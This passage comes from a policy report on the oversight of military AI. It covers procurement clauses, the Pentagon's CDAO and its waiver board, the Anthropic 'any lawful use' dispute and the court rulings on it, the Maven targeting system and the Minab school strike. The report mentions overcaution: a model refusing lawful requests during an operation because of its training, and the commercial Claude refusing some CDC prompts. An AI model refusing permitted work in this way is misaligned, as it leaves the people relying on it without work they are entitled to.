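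| Notice of updates | The supplier gives 60 days' notice and installs nothing without written consent | The army keeps the version it tested |
| Acceptance criteria | The final payment follows winter trials run by independent testers | The army can reject the drone |
| Limits on use of the army's data | The supplier may not train products for other customers on the army's footage | The army can end the contract and claim damages |

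Limits on use can also bind the buyer. If the army promised not to fly the drone near towns, the supplier could object if it learned of a breach.

The clauses depend on each other. An error rate of one in 1,000 means little unless the contract also specifies who pays for the 2,995 faultless trials needed to support it and whether a retrained model must pass them again. The army can also waive a contractual duty more easily than a statutory one. If a commander wants the drone before winter, the programme office and the supplier can agree to drop the snow trials without anyone else's consent.

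It is hard to tell how often contracts contain such terms. Goussac and Boulanin studied faster AI procurement in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, using public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They found states working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps and trying new methods of assurance. But they found it "difficult to establish" how those states were applying their responsible AI commitments within the faster processes. They recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test methods. This would help suppliers design for the requirements from the start and let outsiders see whether a principle had produced any requirement.

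### The CDAO's place in the hierarchy

The CDAO would be a natural office to demand such terms in the Pentagon, but it has mainly written policy and encouraged the use of AI. Its predecessor, the JAIC, began in 2018 under the chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which reported directly to her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The functions the Pentagon gave the office in February 2022 did not include approving individual systems, but its head could take an objection directly to the department's second most senior official.

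The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued its responsible AI strategy in June 2022. The strategy led to a toolkit that helps project teams find where they depart from the Pentagon's AI principles. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) quotes the CDAO describing this process as "voluntary". The strategy therefore gave teams a better way to find problems but did not give the CDAO power to refuse a system that had them.

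The Inspector General found that a directive setting out the CDAO's authority, due by June 2022, was still a draft two years later, as was the accompanying instruction. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff, and said the missing policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role. The Inspector General was mainly worried that the Pentagon might not get the full benefit of AI. But the delay would also have weakened any attempt by the CDAO to stop a project, since a programme manager could reasonably have asked which rule gave it the right to do so. In November 2024 the office was still preparing to issue the instruction.

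On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought the armed forces would take it as a sign that AI was not a priority, while supporters expected closer links between research and use. The CDAO had no veto before the move, but its objections now go first to an official whom Feinberg had asked to speed up delivery. Congress could restore the CDAO's direct reporting line, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, after senior officials reportedly complained that the same arrangement had "impeded its influence".

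### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO some stronger powers in the AI strategy memorandum he signed on 9 January 2026, but they mostly help it overcome refusals by other parts of the department. The CDAO can order any part of the department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security rules. An organisation that refuses has seven days to justify its refusal to the research under secretary.

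In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth listed network authorisations, testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He ordered the research under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements" and to refer other obstacles to a higher official. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* identifies that official as the deputy secretary.

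The Board cannot waive statutory duties, but it could waive almost every other American check described so far, including the rule that test data must be independent of the contractor's training data. Hegseth did not name the Board's members or set an expiry date for waivers. He also did not require the Board to give reasons or consult the official who imposed a requirement. It is unclear what the Board has waived, and the memorandum does not require it to publish its decisions.

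The under secretary, Emil Michael, therefore oversees both the CDAO and the office that runs the Board. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. He may do each job conscientiously, but open disagreement between these roles is unlikely when one person holds them all.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage neither mentions nor repeals the five principles of 2020. It says models must be free of ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and of usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". The 2020 principles placed duties mainly on the department's own people, whereas these requirements apply to what suppliers sell. The CDAO had to bring all existing AI guidance into line.

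To apply the first requirement, the CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. Hegseth did not define objectivity. A benchmark might test whether a chatbot slants its answers to political questions, but it would have little relevance to a drone that misidentifies tractors as tanks. Writing the benchmarks gives the CDAO some influence over purchases, but not the right to approve each one.

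The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to apply the second by putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The drone's supplier could then no longer forbid lawful winter flights, even though it knew about the errors in snow. It could presumably still warn the army that it did not guarantee the software in snow. The army would have to decide how to respond, and its own rules on testing and autonomous weapons would still apply unless somebody waived them.

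### Speed and the negotiable exception

Hegseth justifies the memorandum by arguing that delay is dangerous. He describes military AI as a race in which forces using models that are months old will fall behind, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also expects small teams that give new software to troops will learn about its faults within days. Michael likewise said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

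This argument is persuasive for software whose mistakes are easy to fix. If a program drafts bad supply orders, a clerk can correct them, and its makers may learn more from a week of real use than from six months of paperwork. The argument is weaker for target recognition. If the army applied the memorandum's 30-day goal for fielding new commercial models to the drone, testers running 20 encounters a day could complete 600 trials. Even with no failures, these would support only a claim that the software is wrong less than about once in 200 encounters, while the army wanted one in 1,000.

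The metrics that Hegseth ordered may also favour speed. The CDAO must track how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine which systems keep their funding. A popular but unreliable system could therefore stay funded if the figures for mission impact leave out mistaken strikes.

The article *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises the memorandum for assuming that oversight must come at the expense of speed. It argues that Hegseth turned governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception", and that the "any lawful use" clause moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. Goussac and Boulanin likewise warn against assuming that states must choose between speed and legal commitments, because states might then cut the steps that put those commitments into practice.

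The Pentagon could already waive some requirements before 2026, but the older waiver for autonomous weapons covers only one review, requires urgent military need and now has to be reported to Congress. The Board can waive every non-statutory requirement, with no stated test of need. In that sense the critics are right about the rule, although its effect depends on waivers that nobody outside the department can count. Moving responsibility to the government is easier to defend, since the government chooses how to use the software. It becomes a problem if the department accepts that responsibility and then waives the checks needed to exercise it.

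### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

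That autumn the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The objection to autonomous warfare is largely about engineering, which a supplier should understand well, but the objection to surveillance also involves a judgement about what the law should forbid, and a software company has no special authority on that.

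Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

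The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said the approval role referred to a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, this requirement was the closest thing to a veto in the dispute, because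 an officer with minutes to decide would have needed the company's permission.

Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how forces used Claude in an operation. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

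Anthropic's evidence about its technical control over Claude went unrebutted in the California case:

| Means of control | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid a use, but not see or technically prevent it |
| Training | Influence which requests Claude refuses; in 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Monitoring | Include software that scores prompts for risk, but not see the scores or intervene |
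| New versions | Offer a replacement model, which the department and cloud providers test before use |
| Remote access | Nothing: it could not alter or shut down a model already deployed |

A model could unexpectedly refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation, most plausibly because of its training. Tests before deployment should find many such cases, but the department cannot test every request.

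### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures within weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

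Disputes under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the department's need to obtain AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

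The administration was divided by September, when a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

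The ruling depended largely on how the judges read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilful operation or control, whether or not the motive was bad. The majority therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable. A supplier that openly forbade the use of its drone in snow might then risk exclusion, although the department would still have to decide that the limit justified it.

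On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling on the parallel designation was still in effect when the Washington judges decided the case.

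### Safeguard or unaccountable veto

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises its argument, which has three main premises:

1. Decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.
2. A supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can influence those decisions.
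3. This influence can endanger an operation even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage it.

Amodei accepted the first premise in his public refusal, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The second premise is true only to the extent that the government depends on the supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If he was right, the company could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from building them with another model. Its refusal would become something like a veto if no substitute existed, or if forces came to rely on Claude and the company could interrupt the service.

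The opposing argument is that a supplier adds protection by declining to sell for a dangerous use, and does so without forcing the government to do anything. The company that trained a model has seen it fail in ways that a buyer may not discover for months. Existing law may also permit uses that Congress has never considered, and the department's internal checks may be weak or waivable.

However, nobody elected the company, and its judgement may reflect its reputation, its profits or the politics of its owners. If suppliers are free to refuse to support mass surveillance, they are also free to refuse to support the defence of an ally they dislike. Refusal is also a fragile safeguard, because a rival can accept the contract, the company can change its mind, and Anthropic could not see whether the department was respecting its terms.

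Judged as a responsible AI role, the supplier is independent of the programme and knows the model well, but has little evidence about how forces use the model. The programme does not need the supplier's consent if it can use another one. However, the refusal, the reasons for it and the government's response are on record, which is unusual for military AI.

A supplier's open refusal before signing a contract seems acceptable in a democracy, since officials can reject the terms and buy elsewhere, but a hidden ability to change or stop software during an operation does not. It would be better for Congress to set limits on the two disputed uses than for any company to do so through its terms of service, because a statute would bind every supplier and the department, and voters could replace the people who wrote it. Until Congress does so, penalties for open refusal may make suppliers reluctant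 to admit what their products cannot safely do.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, addresses the danger of hidden interference by prohibiting material changes that the government has not approved. Deployed versions of Claude already met this standard, according to the evidence before Lin. The rule matters more for cloud services that suppliers update continuously, and it gives the drone's buyers a strong reason to insist on notice of updates and the right to refuse them.

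Its rule on ending contracts applies only to companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Declining one proposed clause would probably not count, but enforcing the same restriction through several contracts might. The policies include rigorous testing as well as respect for the chain of command, so an agency could in principle use the rule against a supplier that kept concealing bad test results.

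Ending a contract is milder than a supply chain designation, which can also keep a company out of other firms' defence work. Termination can still hurt the forces that use the software. In March the Pentagon gave its own organisations 180 days to remove Claude. Agency heads may grant temporary exceptions, which would allow some time to find a replacement. The original contract could also give the army buying the drone the right to keep running the tested version for a fixed period after the agreement ends.

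## The power to stop a system in operations

A commander can reject any recommendation from a military AI system in service, but it is much less clear who can withdraw the whole system from use. This became a practical question in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help them strike targets at great speed, and on the first day a strike hit a girls' school.

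### Who controls a system in service

Suppose a headquarters uses a program that searches satellite images and intelligence records, then ranks buildings for possible attack. An operator checks its suggestions. A legal adviser tells the commander whether an attack would be lawful, and civilian-harm staff estimate who else might be hurt. The commander decides. Details vary between armed forces, but their powers are usually something like this:

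| Person | One strike | The whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can discard a suggestion | Can report a fault |
| Legal adviser | Can advise that the attack would be unlawful | Can advise against relying on the program |
| Civilian-harm staff | Can warn that civilians are present | Can report a pattern of mistakes |
| Commander | Can refuse | Can order the commander's own units to stop using it |
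| Manager of the software | Normally has no say | Can switch it off or restore an earlier version, usually on orders |
| Defence minister or secretary | Seldom involved | Can order its removal everywhere |

The law strongly supports anyone who objects to a particular strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites two duties in customary law. Forces must take all feasible precautions to verify their targets, and they must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. An adviser who learns that a building is a school can therefore tell the commander that the attack has to stop. Neither duty expressly requires anyone to suspend the software that suggested the building as a target.

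Lack of time restricts what an adviser can do. In The Cove's imagined strike, the legal officer has only thirty of the commander's ninety seconds. The author suggests that the legal officer work through a prepared script, whose first question is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The author also proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which another officer would have to agree to riskier strikes recommended by AI. This would give that officer a veto over individual strikes but add some delay, which each unit would have to cap in advance.

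Refusing mistaken strikes one at a time does not correct the fault that produced them. Suppose the program recommends 1,000 buildings as targets, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong because they rest on out-of-date records. If the staff catch 15 of these, the commander refuses those strikes and approves the other five. The 15 refusals are good evidence that someone should check the records, but officers on different shifts may have made them. Unless somebody collects the refusals and has the authority to act on them, the program will make the same kind of mistake the next day.

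### Britain's rule on taking a system out of use

JSP 936 comes closest to a written rule on withdrawal. It requires staff to halt the development or deployment of an AI system if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or there is a catastrophic risk. The halt lasts until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Staff must stop the system "in a safe manner", which matters if, for example, the same program warns troops of incoming missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones. Such a system must be "taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level".

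The directive helps make this workable by also requiring teams to define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, set performance targets, and monitor both while it is in use. For the program that ranks buildings, a team might decide that it is outside its limits if a monthly check finds more than one error in 100, or if it is moved from open desert to a city. The directive also says that a relevant expert should make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions.

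However, the directive does not identify who must order the halt. The person most likely to do so is the risk owner, who has to judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence justifies relying on the system. The RAISO must ensure that staff identify and manage any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness, but has no explicit power to order a withdrawal. The directive also does not define "the appropriate level" for the review that would let the system return. If it means the level that originally approved the system, an Army program could go back for review to the same Army officials who had accepted its risks.

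Withdrawing software also depends on whether people can still do the job without it. The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to include difficult situations that force users back to older ways of working. Such training may be as important as the rule itself. If a headquarters no longer has enough analysts to prepare targets by hand, withdrawing the software would halt much of its campaign, and a wartime commander would have a strong reason to find the software's behaviour acceptable.

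### The nearest equivalents elsewhere

The table compares the British rule with the nearest provisions in the American, Australian and NATO policies discussed earlier. Its "probable" answers are based on ordinary military authority, because the published principles do not name anyone. Internal or classified orders may be more specific.

| Organisation | Nearest published provision | Who can trigger it | Who can lift it |
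|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | A system outside acceptable bounds must leave use until reviewed | Not named; probably the risk owner or commander | Reviewers at an undefined "appropriate level" |
| Pentagon | People must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Probably a commander for one command, or the secretary for the whole department | Probably the person who gave the order, or a superior |
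| Australian Department of Defence | The Accountable Officer must monitor and address unintended harm | The Accountable Officer, by implication | Probably the same officer, or a superior |
| NATO | Much the same as the Pentagon's | Probably the commander whose headquarters uses the system | Probably the same commander, or a superior |

Other officials can stop a system for narrower reasons. For example, those who authorise software for military networks could presumably withdraw approval after a security breach.

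The clearest public example of the US withdrawing a military AI system is the 180-day order to remove Claude, which followed a contract dispute and had little to do with how well the software worked. Hudson cites a Reuters report that Palantir then had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven. The episode shows that the department's leaders can order a widely used model out of service. It also suggests that removal can take months once other software depends on the model, which is far too slow when a fault is endangering civilians. In an emergency, the affected function would have to be switched off first and replaced later.

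### How targeting software passes between the roles

The program that ranks buildings is a decision-support system, so it may reach a headquarters without the approvals that an autonomous weapon needs. Weapons officials can assume that a commander will make the final decision, and the commander can assume that somebody has approved the software. The legal adviser, who sees a finished file on one building, may not know how the program ranked it or how old the underlying record is. Each of them has done part of the job, but nobody may have asked whether the program is reliable enough to influence this list.

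JSP 936 recommends that teams ask what other information the operator has, trace where that information came from, and include the AI's influence in their risk analysis. A commander with three independent sources can treat the program's ranking as a lead, but if the commander has no other source, the ranking in practice determines where they look.

Software can also influence an attack by leaving information out. Hudson argues that it can make some sites look urgent and keep other information from the people who decide. An adviser cannot easily object to an attack on a school if the program shows only an old military label for the site.

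The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. This would close part of the gap between weapons and software, but it would not require anyone to suspend a system after a disaster. For Australia, The Cove proposes that lawyers review a decision-support system again whenever its underlying model is updated, retrained or replaced. Removing Claude from Maven would have called for such a review, because a different model might make different mistakes on the same intelligence.

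### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, weakens the protection that a human decision is supposed to provide. Suppose an officer catches nine out of ten mistakes when examining recommendations properly. If the officer examines only half the recommendations and accepts the rest, the catch rate falls to 45%, although a person has still approved every strike.

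Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official quoted earlier on Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn studied the tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how they described the adviser, including whether they said it was highly competent or had been tested.

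People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their answers. A short introductory course might therefore turn sceptical officers into overconfident ones. The experiment cannot prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned only the advice, not people's existing knowledge. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes in identifying aircraft put no lives at risk.

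Evidence from real targeting is harder to interpret. In an analysis relayed by The Cove, defence researcher Peter Layton links Israel's Lavender system to automation bias and "action bias", a preference for doing something over waiting. According to an account from six unnamed intelligence officers, Israeli personnel approved its recommendations after 20 seconds and treated them like the conclusions of human analysts. The Israeli military called the published figures baseless and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. Even if the 20-second figure is right, it does not show how much checking took place beforehand.

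### How fast American forces struck Iran

In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Within a month the total reached 13,000. Hudson puts the number of American strikes at 13,500 and, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a target to combining reports about one analysts already knew about, so the figure does not show how many targets the software suggested.

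One thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had almost 29 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the time spent on each target, which is the figure that matters for human judgement.

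Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for the war, said in March that a "variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. The same month, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use. According to a Washington Post report cited by Hudson, Maven and Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets, so planning that had taken weeks was done in real time.

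Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. He may be right about the strategy. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, while Iran continued to fight. Feldstein also argued that when a machine combines the intelligence, a single design flaw can affect many targets and each reviewer has little time to notice it, which bears more directly on the power to refuse.

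### The school at Minab

On 28 February a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a military compound. The public evidence about it varies a good deal in strength:

| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| How many people died? | O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children; Iranian authorities have reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths |
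| Who was responsible? | An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible; the Pentagon has published no final conclusion |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Press reports, many relying on unnamed officials, indicate that it was |
| Did people ignore warnings or rely too heavily on AI? | Press reports have given both as causes, but the Pentagon has not confirmed either |
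| What did Maven or Claude do in this strike? | Nobody has disclosed this |

Maven was widely used on the first day, so it is plausible that the system handled information about the compound. This does not show that the system selected the school, or that a person working without it would have avoided the mistake. An analyst using a paper map and an old record could have chosen the same building. Even if a person made the decision, the software could still have contributed to the mistake, because that person may have relied on what it displayed.

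Information that could have corrected the mistake was easy to find. A Reuters investigation cited by Hudson found that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite images. Planners probably chose the compound well before the war, since it was a first-day target. If so, the short time available on 28 February does not explain why nobody updated the record. Someone needed to compare the record with recent images, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

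American officials say the United States never intentionally targets civilians, while Iranian officials call the strike a war crime, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*. The American statement addresses intention, but not whether forces took enough care.

Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether this is true while the investigation's evidence remains secret. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His uncertainty is believable because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its deployed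 models, which also means the company could not have stopped the strike.

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The department delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June senators proposed blocking Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

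The case also shows a weakness in rules that apply only to unintended behaviour. If Maven did use an outdated record, it may have worked as its engineers intended, so a commander might see no reason to deactivate it under the American principle. The British directive is broader because it counts relevant data as part of the software and requires a halt when severe harm is occurring, whatever the cause. A British official could therefore suspend a targeting system because of outdated records, even if its code had no fault.

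### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had been building an organisation to catch this sort of mistake. Its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response strategy called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the programme in 2025 as Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

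The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon established in 2023 to support this work, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. These figures come from an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the centre's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. The civilian-harm team at CENTCOM shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

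Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, but he cut it (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). Rose and Allam wrote in August that criticism might lead to a partial restoration. The next month, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

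CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. That is plausible, but deaths also depend on how much a country bombs and where, so the total does not show how many people the staff would have saved. A smaller staff may also miss more of the deaths.

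In February 2025 Hegseth also moved to replace the judge advocates general, the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters he did not think the lawyers he was removing were well suited to giving recommendations when commanders receive lawful orders, and said in a television interview that he did not want lawyers acting as "roadblocks". A defence secretary may reasonably want lawyers who help commanders find lawful ways to fight, but a headquarters legal adviser who saw three senior posts change hands could also conclude that objecting often would harm their career. There is no public evidence that the replacements affected the legal advice on Minab.

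### Whether advisers could have stopped the strikes

Neither the lawyers nor the civilian-harm staff had a published power to halt a strike against the commander's wishes, and neither could suspend Maven. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the centre before losing his post in 2025, told Turse that it had "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations". He was describing the centre after it was reduced, but even at full strength its job was mainly to train, assess and advise.

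Advice could still have been enough to stop the strike at Minab. If a lawyer or analyst had told the commander that the building was a school full of children, the commander would have had a legal duty to call off the attack. The difficulty was finding out that it was a school. A lawyer whose file described a military building would probably have approved the strike, and a more independent lawyer with the same file might have too.

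Civilian-harm staff had a better chance of correcting the file, provided they reached it in time. If a basic check of recent images and public websites takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. CENTCOM's former team of ten could have finished in a little over a week of normal working hours, while one person would need more than 12 weeks. The cuts removed most of the staff responsible for these checks, but nobody can say that the cuts caused the deaths. The larger team might still have missed the school or concentrated on other targets.

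Staff could also have helped after the strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that many civilian deaths come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A team that investigated Minab immediately could have searched the remaining target list for other old records near schools, without waiting for a finding on who was to blame. Lewis also observed that armed forces seldom ask suppliers for features that protect civilians. They could easily request a warning when a target's record is more than a year old.

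### An automatic stop after grave harm

Hudson proposes that Congress take some discretion away from commanders through a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and approvals, and a public explanation of its role. He compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, where engineers stop releasing new features once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. His rule is stricter because it would suspend the existing system as well as new versions. The Red Cross has recommended a less automatic approach, with reviews after operations, and new tests or suspension when concerns arise about reliability, safety or legality.

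An automatic rule would help an officer who suspects a fault but does not want to be the person who slows a war. But an enemy could fabricate reports of civilian deaths to trigger it, and analysts who lost a useful tool might make more mistakes by hand. The rule's effect would depend largely on who decided whether the evidence was credible and which missions were comparable. If CENTCOM decided both, it could define the next mission as different and keep using the system.

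A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. An official outside the targeting staff could suspend the suspect function for a few days, and only a named senior leader could restore it sooner, with written reasons sent to Congress. After Minab, that might have meant barring Maven's older records from use in new strikes until analysts had checked them against recent images, while the rest of the system kept running.

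## What documented cases show about influence on fielded systems

An adviser with no power to stop a military AI system may still change it. An ethicist might persuade the supplier of the hypothetical drone to add winter images to its training data, or a lawyer might persuade the army to fly it only in open country. A role has influence if a system's design, conditions of use, timing or fielding would have been different without it. Ethics and assurance staff have worked on several named systems, but no public record firmly establishes that they changed one that armed forces went on to use.

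### Why influence is hard to prove

The definition relies on a comparison that nobody can observe directly. If the drone's supplier had already ordered winter images when the ethicist asked for them, the ethicist did not cause the change. Influence can also be harmful, as when a reviewer delays a sound drone for six months over a formality.

Most of the evidence is secret, and much of what is public comes from people with a reason to report success, such as the British RAISOs describing their own organisations. The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), for example, named Meredith Whittaker, who had led protests at Google against military contracts, as a consultant on its responsible AI guidelines. But according to the technology news site Input, a spokesperson for the AI Now Institute, where Whittaker was faculty director, said Whittaker had met officials only once, to raise concerns about the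 project's direction. The spokesperson also warned that naming her could be a form of "ethics-washing".

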